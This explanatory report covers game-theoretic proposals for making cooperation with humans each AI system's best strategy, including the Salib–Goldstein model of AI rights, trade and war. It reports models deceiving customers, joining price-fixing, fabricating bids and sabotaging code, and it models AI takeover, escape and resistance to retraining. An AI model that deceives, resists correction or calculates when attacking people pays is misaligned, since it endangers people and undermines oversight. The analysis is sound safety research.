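# Cooperation with Humans as a Strategic Equilibrium for AI Systems

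## Cooperation as a value and cooperation as a strategy

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people want them to. Most of its methods change the system itself. Developers train a model in the hope that it will come to care about human welfare, or about following human instructions, for its own sake. A smaller body of writing is about the system's surroundings, and whether developers could arrange a population of AI systems so that treating people well is each system's best move, whatever it values. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. For example, a shopkeeper who cares only about money still has reason to give regular customers the right change.

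Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses, has models run a vending machine for a year in simulation, with the goal of finishing with as much money as possible. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a simulated customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then kept the money, reasoning that every dollar matters.

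Suppose a model in that position pays the refund. It may pay because it cares about the customer, in which case its honesty rests on a trained value, meaning something a system cares about for its own sake as a result of training. Or it may pay because it expects a complaint, a lost customer or a shutdown to be worse for it than paying. An observer who sees only the payment cannot tell which reason applies. In both cases the model has a cooperative disposition, meaning a settled tendency to cooperate with others, whatever produces it.

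Andon Labs believes it has seen both kinds of restraint. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that had dropped most of its predecessors' deceptions and seemed to fear the consequences when it declined a dishonest deal. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 turned down a price-fixing scheme as risky and probably against the rules. In another, it considered whether anyone would report it for collusion, found nothing in the simulation's rules against it, and went ahead, raising the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stayed out of such schemes, explaining that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. These runs illustrate the difference but don't prove it, because a model's written reasoning may not show why it acts, and Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation.

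### Two uses of the word "alignment"

By a common definition, an AI system is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do, whatever its reason for trying. In one use of the word, the system shares the person's goals. In the other, it has its own goals and does what the person wants because the exchange benefits both. The stock example is an AI that cares only about making paperclips. Someone could hire it and get good work from it, while the AI spent its wages on paperclips. It would be aligned in the second sense but almost completely misaligned in the first.

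Some disagreements about how hard alignment is arise because people differ on whether AI systems must value cooperation or only benefit from it. Those who expect a far more capable system to have no use for trade with humans think it would need to share human goals, while those who expect law, contracts and the presence of other agents to keep trade worthwhile think something less than shared goals would be enough.

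The two kinds of cooperation also require different things from training. To align a system through values, developers must decide what it should care about, train it to care about that rather than something similar, and verify the result. Small errors may be dangerous, because a very capable system could pursue a slightly wrong goal to extremes. Alignment through strategy depends less on the system's goals and more on its competence. The system must foresee the consequences of its actions and give some weight to the future, and someone outside it must keep the penalties for mistreating people large and likely enough to matter.

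Training can make it hard to tell whether a system values cooperation or only uses it as a strategy. *Half-baked alignment idea*, a post by the pseudonymous forum user ozb, proposes training AI agents among others of very different intelligence, in an environment that rewards cooperation, so that each learns to respect weaker agents because it wants respect from stronger ones. A system trained this way might still cooperate out of calculation, or it might have come to value cooperation regardless of reward. ozb seems to want the second outcome, at least in part. In the discussion under the post, ozb describes using the environment to train a fixed "conscience" that would then set goals for a smarter component, and the follow-up, *More thoughts resulting from my previous post*, explicitly lists the intended principles as values.

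The difference between valuing cooperation and using it as a strategy becomes clearer when circumstances change. A system that pays refunds only because customers complain will stop once complaints no longer reach anyone, while a system that cares about the customer has no such reason to stop. A commenter on ozb's proposal objected that an AI that can still learn after training will notice when it can do well without cooperating with humans, and that its earlier conditioning will then count for little. Trained values can also fail, because a value learned in one set of situations may lead to different behavior in another, even if the system's incentives stay the same. With strategic cooperation, an outsider can at least look for failures at the points where cheating has become profitable.

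### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists use a two-player game, the prisoner's dilemma, to study the temptation to cheat. Each player either cooperates (here, deals honestly) or defects (cheats) without knowing what the other will do. The computer scientist Conitzer uses the payoffs below in *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don’t Resemble Us*. This report labels the two players as an AI system and a person, and the first number in each cell is the AI's payoff.

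| | Person cooperates | Person defects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **AI defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the person cooperates, the AI earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the person defects, the AI earns 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, one that does better than the alternatives whatever the other player does. The person faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

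Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. Mutual defection is one because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0.

The payoffs in the table can illustrate the difference between cooperation as a value and as a strategy. In this game, cooperating always lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. An AI that gives the person's payoff more than half the weight of its own will therefore prefer to cooperate whatever the person does, so the AI no longer faces a dilemma. Training that produces this weighting changes how much the AI values each outcome, while the strategic approach leaves those values alone and changes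 the game.

An AI that cares about the person would also cheat if the gain were large enough. If exploiting a cooperator yielded 5 instead of 3, even an AI that weighed the person's payoff equally with its own would cheat, because 5 is more than the combined 4 from mutual cooperation. Only something closer to an outright refusal to cheat would keep the AI cooperating however large the gain.

### Playing more than once

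The best-known way to change the game is to repeat it. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe repetition as many game theorists' standard explanation for why people cooperate more than the one-round analysis suggests. The effect of repetition depends on the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the current one. Suppose both players adopt the "grim trigger" strategy: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect forever.

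With a continuation probability of 0.9, the players can expect ten rounds in all, so an AI that keeps cooperating expects a total payoff of 20. If it cheats at once, it expects only 12, from 3 in the first round and 1 in each of about nine later rounds. Cheating gains the AI 1 now and loses it 1 in every later round, so cooperating is better when the AI expects more than one further round, which means a continuation probability above one half. At 0.25, the AI would do better to cheat, with an expected payoff of about 3.3 rather than 2.7. A better-than-even chance of meeting again therefore gives an entirely selfish AI enough reason to cooperate, just as caring about the person more than half as much as itself did in the single round.

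This kind of cooperation depends on a threat, which may not be credible. Game theorists therefore use a stricter standard, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies remain an equilibrium after every possible history of play, including unexpected ones, so no agent relies on a threat that it would not carry out. Grim trigger meets this standard because once someone has defected, each player expects the other to defect forever, and the best reply is to defect as well.

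Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, relies on a threat to retaliate that is not credible. The strategy is famous for its success in the computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Suppose the game has the standard payoffs and a 0.9 probability of continuing after each round, and the AI defects once before returning to tit for tat. If the person retaliates, as tit for tat requires, the two will alternate defections and the person will get 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, worth about 15.8 in expectation. Letting the offence pass would restore mutual cooperation, worth 20. A person who thinks ahead will therefore let it pass, and an AI that thinks ahead will know that. This matters for any scheme that relies on penalties to protect humans, since a capable system may be good at working out which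 penalties nobody would actually impose.

Repetition permits cooperation without requiring it. Two players who defect in every round, whatever has happened before, are also in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because a player who cooperates alone gets 0 for that round instead of 1. Many other equilibria lie between full cooperation and constant defection. The general result is a family of theorems known as the folk theorem. If the players give enough weight to the future, almost any division of the available payoffs can be sustained as an equilibrium of the repeated game, so long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold it to. In the standard payoffs that minimum is 1, which a player can always secure by defecting.

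For example, suppose the AI and the person cooperate for three rounds out of four, the AI exploits the person in the fourth, and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent mutual defection. The AI then averages 2.25 a round and the person 1.5. At a continuation probability of 0.9, neither gains by departing, and the person tolerates the regular cheating because permanent mutual defection would be worse. So proving that an equilibrium with some cooperation exists does not prove that people do well in it. Nor does it show which equilibrium the players will end up in, or whether a rare type of defector could spread through the population.

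Conitzer and Oesterheld are wary of relying on repetition because some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once. They also report experiments by Moon and Conitzer on a social network, where players can respond to a defection only after news of it has passed from player to player. As conditions gradually changed, the group able to sustain cooperation shrank suddenly from everyone to no one.

### Why people look for a strategic route

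Interest in cooperation as a strategy comes largely from doubts about instilling it as a value. *AI Co-operation and AI Alignment*, a forum post responding to the July 2026 attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reviews the familiar difficulties. People's values conflict, even within one person, and nobody knows how to write them into code or keep an AI's values stable over time. The post also raises the concern that a perfectly obedient AI would look a lot like a slave, and would probably obey a few powerful people rather than everyone. It asks whether cooperation between parties with different goals might be easier to achieve, but acknowledges that this idea may be naive.

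Evidence from recent models gives these doubts some support. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies in which leading models, acting as agents, sabotaged code and assisted fraud. Good conduct in one model has also not reliably carried over to the next. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiating tactics, which Opus 4.8 had largely dropped, returned in Fable 5. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids while reaching a record average balance of $11,182. The vending results come from simulations that reward profit, so they are weak evidence of how often a deployed model would cheat, but they make it hard to assume that training has already solved the problem.

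Another reason to pay attention to the incentives between AI systems, even if training works well, is that agents with nearly right values can still produce bad outcomes. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that jointly provide a service whose quality equals the lower of their two contributions, on a scale from 0 to 7. Both agents care mostly about quality, as humans do, but each has a slight incentive to contribute less than the other. When both contribute 7, each gets a payoff of 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. The same incentive exists at every level above 0, so the only equilibrium is for both to contribute nothing, which gives the lowest possible quality.

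Proposals for making such incentives favour people use three devices. The first is for developers to randomly vary how AI systems react to the mistreatment of humans, so that no system can be sure which others would punish it. The second is to fill the population with copies of the same program, so that each has reason to expect the others to choose as it does. The third relies on a system's uncertainty about whether an agent it meets, or one that may be watching, is stronger than it is, which makes decent behaviour safer.

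Most of the early proposals are short forum posts that make modest claims. ozb's is one paragraph long. *Achieving AI alignment through deliberate uncertainty in multiagent systems*, which combines copying with doubt about hidden supervisors, opens with a warning that the idea is crazy and probably won't work. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) makes a more general case for helping groups with different values when doing so requires little sacrifice, unless they prove uncooperative. A related proposal, *the case for satiating cheaply satisfied ai preferences*, also aims to change incentives without changing values. Developers would satisfy an AI's harmless but unintended wants so that it doesn't need to evade their control to satisfy them itself.

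These posts draw, often without citing it, on a much older theory. Conitzer and Oesterheld trace the argument for cooperating with one's own copy to Douglas Hofstadter in 1983, and programs that cooperate when they recognise their own code to papers from 1984 and 1988. They date Axelrod's account of his tournaments to 1984. In the repeated games at the centre of that theory, each player can hurt the other by defecting. People facing far more capable AI systems may lose that power, in which case the penalty for mistreating them has to come from an enforcer, an agent that punishes others for harming a third party.

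## When peace with humans pays, and how a shift in power changes that

Cooperation based on self-interest lasts only while each side expects to do better by keeping the peace than by breaking it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein offer what they believe is the first formal game-theoretic model of when that would be true of humans and advanced AI. They argue that current law gives each side a reason to attack the other, and that both would have more to gain from trade than from war if AI systems had the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue.

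The argument applies to an AI that has goals at least partly different from people's, can predict how others will respond to it, and is moderately powerful, meaning within a wide range around human ability. People can switch off a weaker system. A far stronger one could defeat humanity at little risk and might want nothing that people could offer. A moderately powerful AI has some chance of escaping or overthrowing human control, but an all-out fight could destroy it.

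### The game under current law

Salib and Goldstein treat humanity as one player and AI systems as the other, much as scholars of war treat whole states as single players. Today an AI system is the property of the company that made it, and the company may retrain or delete it at will. The company often has good reason to do so, because a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI can't achieve its current goals if it is deleted or retrained, so it has reason to resist. If it resists, the police and the government will side with the company, so the AI must expect to fight far more people than the company employs.

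Each player has two moves. To "attack" is to try to disempower the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The authors assume that any attack is all-out, because a partial one would leave the other side able to strike back. To "ignore" is to leave the other side alone and pursue one's own goals. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

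| | Humans ignore | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI ignores** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, with larger payoffs. Each side gets at least 1,000 more by attacking than by ignoring the other, whatever the other does, so both attack and each ends up with 1,000.

The payoffs are based on the assumptions that the winner of a war takes the resources the loser would have used, that fighting destroys some of what both sides want, and that striking is better than being caught defending. Salib and Goldstein say that the exact numbers don't matter as long as their order stays the same. They concede that the order could be different, in which case humans and AI might be playing another game, such as one where each side prefers peace if it trusts the other. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it is a common model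 of life without law and the hardest such game to escape. Their claim that war is the default therefore depends on the payoffs they assumed, which nobody has measured.

The threat of a fine or criminal penalty would not deter an AI that already expects to be deleted, because it has nothing more to lose by misbehaving.

### Why a right not to be harmed does too little

One alternative is to promise the AI that nobody will delete it or change its goals without its consent. Salib and Goldstein call such protections basic negative rights. The owner could still make the AI work for human purposes, so the hostile move for humans is now to exploit the AI, and the AI's peaceful move is to obey.

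| | Humans ignore | Humans exploit |
|---|---|---|
| **AI obeys** | 3,000, 3,000 | 1,500, 3,500 |
| **AI attacks** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Humans do better by exploiting the AI whatever it does. When exploited, the AI gets 1,500 from obeying and 1,000 from war, so it obeys and the equilibrium is peaceful. Oddly, the AI would gain by attacking if humans stopped exploiting it.

This equilibrium also disappears after a small change in the numbers. If attacking an undefended opponent yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans must leave the AI more than 1,000 to keep it obedient, so they get less than 2,999 themselves. They would get 3,000 by not exploiting it at all, so no version of the right gives both sides a reason to do what the equilibrium requires.

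Even when the payoffs favor peace, the AI has reason to doubt that humans will keep their promise. Everything the AI gains from the right is something humans could have taken, so humans benefit from withdrawing the right later. An AI that foresees this will expect an eventual attack, which returns both sides to the original game.

### How trade changes the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein look to ordinary contract law for a right that makes both sides richer. Suppose a buyer and a seller don't trust each other. Each gets 3 if they trade honestly and 1 if they don't trade. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5, and the seller gets nothing. The seller faces the same temptation to cheat, so they don't trade. Courts make the cheat pay damages and legal costs, which reduces the payoff from cheating to 2, less than the 3 from an honest trade.

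Humans and AI systems could not use a contract to promise each other peace, because if the AI broke it and won the conflict, no court would be left to hear the case. The two sides could, however, make small bargains that courts can enforce. People might sell the AI computing time to use as it likes, and the AI might design a vaccine in return. The AI would also need the right to own what it earned, or its owner could take those earnings. And it would need the right to sue anyone who damaged it, or people could threaten damage to get better terms for themselves.

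The AI and the humans can repeat such exchanges indefinitely, whereas a war ends the game. Each side gains 3 per exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges it has gained 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it would get from a surprise attack that was certain to succeed.

That calculation gives a payoff in the distant future the same value as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally only mean that more exchanges were needed, but a discounted total has a limit. If each round is worth a fraction *w* of the round before, an endless series of exchanges is worth 3/(1 − *w*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *w* is above 0.9994. When *w* is 0.95, the total can never exceed 60. Salib and Goldstein present their numbers as schematic, so this doesn't refute them, but it shows that peace requires trade to be large compared with the prize for winning a war, as well as long-lasting.

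Even when trade is valuable enough to make peace an equilibrium, mutual attack remains one too, as the authors acknowledge, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. The more trade is worth relative to victory, the less trust peace requires. In the authors' final table, if long-run trade is worth 6,000 to each side, peace is the better choice as long as the other side is less than 50% likely to attack. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to about 83%. If trade is worth only 5,001, a one-in-a-thousand chance of attack is enough to make attacking the better choice.

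Salib and Goldstein think law could create some of this trust even if it didn't directly change the payoffs. By granting AI systems rights, people would signal that they expect to gain from trade and intend to keep trading.

Reputation might allow AIs to trade without legal rights. In *44*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan pointed out to Salib that much everyday trade depends on reputation. Someone had stolen Filan's phone in Britain, and going to court there would have cost more than the phone was worth. Salib agreed that reputation matters a great deal, but said that it works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and that in larger economies it depends on an underlying legal system. An AI's owner can currently empty the AI's digital wallet legally, because the money belongs to the owner.

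Trade and peace tend to go together among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. But the traders in all these cases were human. Neither side could copy itself, and neither was likely to become so capable within a few years that it no longer needed the other.

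### When the two sides already depend on each other

The original table describes two sides with no prior relationship. A real AI would probably emerge inside an economy that already relied on it, and would rely on people to run power stations and repair data centres. It would also deal with a particular company or government before it dealt with humanity as a whole. Variants of the model change the payoffs to reflect these conditions. The numbers are again illustrative, and all of them are payoffs to the AI.

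| The AI's situation | AI attacks alone | Both keep the peace | Both attack | AI's best reply to peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | Attack |
| Moderate economic ties with humanity | 4,000 | 3,500 | 500 | Attack |
| Deep economic ties with humanity | 3,000 | 4,000 | 500 | Peace |
| Dependent on the company that built it | 1,500 | 4,000 | 200 | Peace |
| Able to survive without that company | 5,000 | 4,000 | 800 | Attack |
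| Part of a state's security system | 1,800 | 3,500 | 700 | Peace |

With moderate ties, humans would now prefer peace if the AI were peaceful, but the AI still gains by attacking, so humans expect an attack and attack too. With deep ties, peace becomes an equilibrium, but mutual attack remains one too. The AI then keeps the peace unless it thinks the chance of a human attack is above two-thirds, while the threshold for humans is an 80% chance of an AI attack.

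The two rows about the company describe the same AI at different times. Early on, it needs the company's computers, money and staff, and destroying the company might also clear the way for a rival's AI. Later, it has other places to run and other partners. Peace is worth 4,000 to it at both stages, but the value of attacking alone rises from 1,500 to 5,000. Peace therefore stops being an equilibrium, even though the AI has the same goals and no new grievance.

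Players might also have more than two options. A state could give the AI reasons to keep the peace by guaranteeing it more computing power over time, giving it a minority say in government and keeping people essential to the upkeep of its hardware. The AI could make itself useful to so many people that the state would lose a lot by removing it. In a three-option version of the game where this arrangement gives each side a payoff of 4,800, the arrangement is an equilibrium and leaves both sides better off than ignoring each other. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, but a weak one, because either side could switch to its new option without losing anything.

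All of these are still two-player games. They vary which human institution the AI faces, but they leave out rival companies, rival states and other AI systems, any of which could make an attack more tempting or help prevent one.

### When an attack would pay

Whether an AI expects to gain more from peace or from attack depends on the value of trade, the losses from war and the chance of winning. Suppose, for illustration, that trade with people is worth 3 a period to an AI, and each period counts for 0.95 as much as the one before. Lasting peace is then worth 60. Victory would be worth 100, defeat would be worth nothing, and fighting would lose the AI 20 either way. An AI with a probability *p* of winning therefore expects 100*p* − 20 from an attack, which is more than the 60 from peace when *p* is above 0.8.

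| Case | Value of peace to the AI | AI attacks if its chance of winning exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 0.8 |
| Trade falls to 1 a period | 20 | 0.4 |
| Each period counts for 0.9 of the last | 30 | 0.5 |
| The attempt costs 40 | 60 | Never attacks |
| Trade falls to 1 and the attempt costs 40 | 20 | 0.6 |

An AI with an even chance of winning would keep the peace in the starting case. If the value of human trade fell to 1 a period, the same AI would attack. People could therefore lose their safety because their work became less valuable, even if the AI's military strength stayed the same.

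Making war less rewarding for an AI helps keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein suggest an emergency system that could shut down a rogue AI some of the time, which would lower its chance of winning, and another that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI tried to take over. Losing chip production would hurt an AI more than it would hurt people, who do most of their computing on simpler hardware. In the example, reducing the prize from 100 to 80 would stop an AI from attacking even if it were certain to win, because victory would leave it with no more than the 60 it already gets from peace.

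### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some deal that both would prefer to fighting. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side would get 40% of the resources on average by fighting, so both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than that.

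Such a deal may not last if the AI grows stronger. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90%, humans could expect only 8% from a war. They could get at most 28% in a deal, since the AI would fight rather than accept less than 72%. If only the division after the change matters, humans do better to fight now, for an expected 40%, than to wait for a deal that would give them at most 28%.

The trading example shows the same problem over time. Suppose that for the humans, as for the AI, trade is worth 3 a period, victory is worth 100, and attacking reduces the attacker's payoff by 20. The AI's chance of winning is 0.3 today and rises by 0.06 a period until it reaches 0.9 after ten periods. An attack today is worth 10 to the AI and 50 to the humans, while lasting peace is worth 60 to each, so neither side wants a war today if the peace will last.

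Peace won't last, because after ten periods the AI can expect 70 from an attack. Humans who trade peacefully until then collect about 24, and their remaining one-in-ten chance of winning adds about 6, for a total of 30. They can get 50 by attacking at once, and only about 45 by trading for one more period and then attacking. So the humans attack immediately, although both sides would have preferred a lasting peace.

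In this situation the AI would gladly promise never to attack, to avoid a war it is likely to lose. But after ten periods, keeping the promise would leave it with 60 instead of 70, and the humans can already work that out. Their fear would ease only if the AI could make its promise binding.

Scholars of international relations call this a commitment problem, as in Robert Powell's 2006 article *War as a Commitment Problem*. Salib and Goldstein draw on another political scientist, James Fearon, to argue that a side that is stronger now but expects to be weaker later has a strong incentive to attack, since it would otherwise have to make large concessions to its rival. They offer as possible examples the First World War and the Peloponnesian War, which Thucydides blamed on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power.

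They use this mainly to argue against basic negative rights, and claim that trade avoids the problem because both sides gain from it. The example suggests that mutual gain is not enough, since the humans attack even though trade is worth 60 to each side. To remove the danger, trade would have to be worth more than 4 a period to the AI, because peace would then be worth more to it than the 80 it could expect from a certain victory. In their final table, they assume this by valuing long-run trade at more than the 5,000 from a successful attack.

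### Would a much stronger AI still trade with people?

How valuable trade remains depends on what people can still sell. Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to eventually outperform people at every economically valuable task. They argue that trade could continue even then because of comparative advantage, the economic principle that a task should go to whoever gives up least by doing it.

Their example is Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour from clients. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, would need an hour and charge $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty. In the same way, an AI whose only goal was to discover prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers. It could do that work better, but the chips it used to control a repair robot would be unavailable to search for primes. The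 economist Noah Smith has made a similar argument about human jobs.

The comparison with Alice fails in one respect because, unlike her, an AI can copy itself to get more work done. Salib and Goldstein answer that copies still need chips and electricity, and that whichever is scarcer will limit how much the AI can do. If chips are scarce, people remain useful because they don't need advanced chips to live. If energy is scarce, people compete with the AI for the resource that limits it. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and let people starve.

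Scarcity can also change over time. An AI short of chips can have more of them made, and each new chip could run a worker that is better and cheaper than a person. Two people on an island with just enough food for both have good reason to divide the work. But if one of them could use the other's food to make a copy of himself, and the copy would work better than his neighbour, he would gain by getting rid of the neighbour.

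Comparative advantage therefore shows only that two parties who are both present can usually gain from exchange. Safety depends on whether the stronger party gains more from exchange than it would from taking what the weaker one owns, and comparative advantage doesn't establish that. People could also keep a comparative advantage in some kind of work and still earn less than the cost of the food, land and energy they need to live. In the attack example, when trade falls from 3 to 1, people still have something worth buying, but an AI would attack with half the chance of winning that it needed before.

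Salib and Goldstein reply that people may stay better than AI at some tasks for longer than expected, for instance where training data is hard to get or the work needs sensitive hands. They also speculate that AI systems trained on human writing might come to prefer that humans do certain things. They argue that a more capable AI gives up more when it does a chore itself, so people who could do the chore become more valuable to it. They add that a very capable AI might build fusion reactors, after which it would no longer compete with people for energy.

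Their other replies concern the speed of change. As old jobs disappeared, people could learn from prices and job offers which new skills AI systems wanted to buy. The AI systems would have their own reasons to invest in those skills, much as companies invest in workers abroad. As AI made other goods cheap, those goods could shrink as a share of the economy, as agriculture and manufacturing did when they became more efficient, and slow, labour-intensive human work could take up a larger share. But the authors admit that there is a limit to how fast people can retrain, and that human advantages might last years rather than decades.

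Gradual change does give people less reason to strike first. In the example where humans start with a 0.7 chance of winning, they do better to keep trading if the AI's chance rises by less than about two percentage points a period. The AI would still attack eventually, but only after more than thirty periods, by which time people would have collected most of the value of a lasting peace. At three points a period, trading until the AI attacks is worth only about 42 to them, so they would do better to attack at once. The speed at which AI overtakes people therefore affects both how long people's work keeps its value and whether either side does better to wait than to attack.

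It is hard to say which side of this dispute is right, because the answer depends on future shortages that nobody can predict. The case for lasting trade is strongest when AI systems are capable but short of something that people don't compete for. It is much less reassuring about an AI that can expand its own hardware and is confident of winning a war.

### Rights that make an AI stronger

Giving AIs property rights to prevent war might itself speed up the shift in power, since an AI could save its earnings and spend them on chips, research, political influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein reply that, in their model, war with a moderately powerful AI is already practically certain without rights, so granting them can't make war more likely and would at worst delay it.

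They concede that a delay could still be disastrous. People have some chance of defeating a moderately powerful AI, and might then learn not to build another. If the AI instead used its rights to grow until it no longer feared people or needed to trade with them, it could attack later and be sure of winning. The reply also depends on the opening table, where the outcome without rights is war. If that war were only possible, giving an AI the means to become much stronger could raise the overall danger.

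To prevent this, the authors would withhold some rights. AI systems would have no right to improve themselves, since sudden growth in their abilities would make people doubt any agreement, and no right to reproduce, since an AI can make copies far faster than people can have children. They would also have no general right to privacy, because each side is more likely to choose war when it can't judge the other's strength. The law would forbid AI systems from building up weapons or political influence, and might require them to report how they use their computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, even if it had done no harm yet.

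These duties become possible because the AI has something to lose. A court can fine an AI that owns property, or bar it from a market where it earns money. Salib and Goldstein therefore see rights as the foundation for regulating AI systems directly, and would rather grant those rights too early than too late.

But a court can collect a fine only from someone it can compel to pay. In the model of buying and selling, a cheat gets 2 instead of 5 because a judge can take the rest. If an AI became strong enough to disregard the judge, cheating would be worth 5 again. The AI might still pay its debts to keep its trading partners, but only as long as it valued their trade. Courts would then be unable to enforce small contracts, just as the authors say they would be unable to enforce a promise of peace.

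A state can enforce an agreement between two people because it is stronger than either of them. If an AI becomes too powerful for human courts to control, those courts can no longer enforce its agreements with people. The enforcer would then have to be something the AI still had reason to fear, and the most likely candidates are other AI systems.

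## Randomised dispositions and doubt about whom to trust

An AI that no human court can compel may still have reason to fear other AI systems, if some of them would punish it for harming people. If it can't tell which ones would, it must treat every system as a possible enforcer, so a small share of enforcers can restrain the rest. Developers could create this doubt by randomly varying the systems' dispositions and keeping the results secret.

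The theory behind this dates from the 1980s, when economists were trying to explain how self-interested players could cooperate in a game that ends on a known date.

### How a small doubt sustains cooperation

Repetition supported cooperation in the earlier examples because another round could always follow. Suppose instead that an AI and a person will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 1,000 times, perhaps because the AI's owner has announced when it will retire the model. In the last round, cooperating can't earn either player any later cooperation, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 999 can change that, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each player ends up with a total payoff of 1,000 instead of the 2,000 they would have received by always cooperating.

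This conclusion requires each player to be certain that the other is self-interested and reasons the same way. In their 1982 paper *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson instead supposed that one player sees a small chance that the other can only play tit for tat. They proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects then has an upper limit, which depends on the size of that chance but not on the length of the game. If the game is long enough, the players cooperate in almost every round.

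The reasoning is easier to follow with grim trigger than with tit for tat. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 5% chance that the person plays grim trigger, and so never cooperates again once the other player defects, and a 95% chance that the person is as self-interested as the AI.

If the AI defects with *n* rounds left, it gets at most 3 now and 1 in each later round, or *n* + 2 in total. If it cooperates until the person defects, it gets 2*n* from a grim-trigger player. From a self-interested person it gets at least *n* − 1, because at worst the person defects immediately and the AI gets 0 in that round and 1 in each later round. Cooperating is therefore worth at least 0.05 × 2*n* + 0.95 × (*n* − 1), which is more than *n* + 2 whenever *n* is above 59.

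So the AI cooperates while at least 60 rounds remain, even though it is 95% sure that the person is self-interested. This gives a self-interested person a reason to imitate a grim-trigger player. If they defected early, they would reveal their type and get only 1 a round from then on, instead of 2 a round until the game is nearly over. Imitation is better for them as long as more than 61 rounds remain, so the two cooperate for at least the first 939 rounds out of 1,000. If the AI thought there was a 1% chance, rather than 5%, that the person was a grim-trigger player, the uncooperative ending could last up to 301 rounds, however long the game was.

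Almost all of this cooperation comes from people who are not grim-trigger players. This unusual type matters because others might benefit from being mistaken for it.

### The choice of unusual type

Doubt doesn't always lead to cooperation. In a 1986 paper on the folk theorem, Fudenberg and Maskin showed that the outcome depends on which unusual type the players suspect. For almost any division of the payoffs that the theorem allows, there is a type that would make that division an equilibrium of a long but finite game if the players thought the type even slightly possible.

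In the earlier pattern, the AI exploits the person in every fourth round and averages 2.25 a round to the person's 1.5. Suppose a few people accept this but defect forever if the AI takes more. A self-interested person would do better by imitating them than by settling for 1 a round, so the regular cheating could continue for most of the game. An unusual type that cooperated whatever the AI did would protect people even less, because the AI would have no reason to hold back.

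Developers who randomise dispositions therefore need to choose carefully how the enforcers among their systems react to the way other systems treat humans. Enforcers should be a kind of conditional cooperator, cooperating with systems that cooperate with humans and withholding cooperation from those that don't. If enforcers overlook small offences, other systems will learn that small offences have no consequences.

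### Hidden enforcers

Suppose an AI can gain 2 by exploiting a person but will lose 10 if an enforcer sees it. With one other agent watching, the expected loss is 10 times the chance that the watcher is an enforcer, so exploitation has no expected net gain once at least 20% of agents are enforcers.

If five agents are watching and developers drew each one's disposition separately, the AI escapes punishment only when none of the five is an enforcer. An enforcer share of about 4.4% is then enough, because it gives a 20% chance that at least one of the five is an enforcer. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* uses the same arithmetic to estimate whether any of several misaligned AIs would help humans. If three AIs each have an independent 20% chance of helping, the chance that at least one will is about 49%, and it rises to 73% if each AI's chance is 35%.

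Five copies of one program share a single disposition, so either all of them are enforcers or none are, and the required share goes back up to 20%. Similarly, a company that runs a million copies of one model has drawn only one disposition, even if many agents appear to be watching.

This assumes that the AI can lose at most 10 in total, as it might if the penalty were a shutdown. If each enforcer could impose a separate loss of 10, five identical watchers would deter the AI at a share of 4%, because it would lose 50 on the rare occasions when it met enforcers. Varying the dispositions therefore matters most when one enforcer can impose as large a loss as five could.

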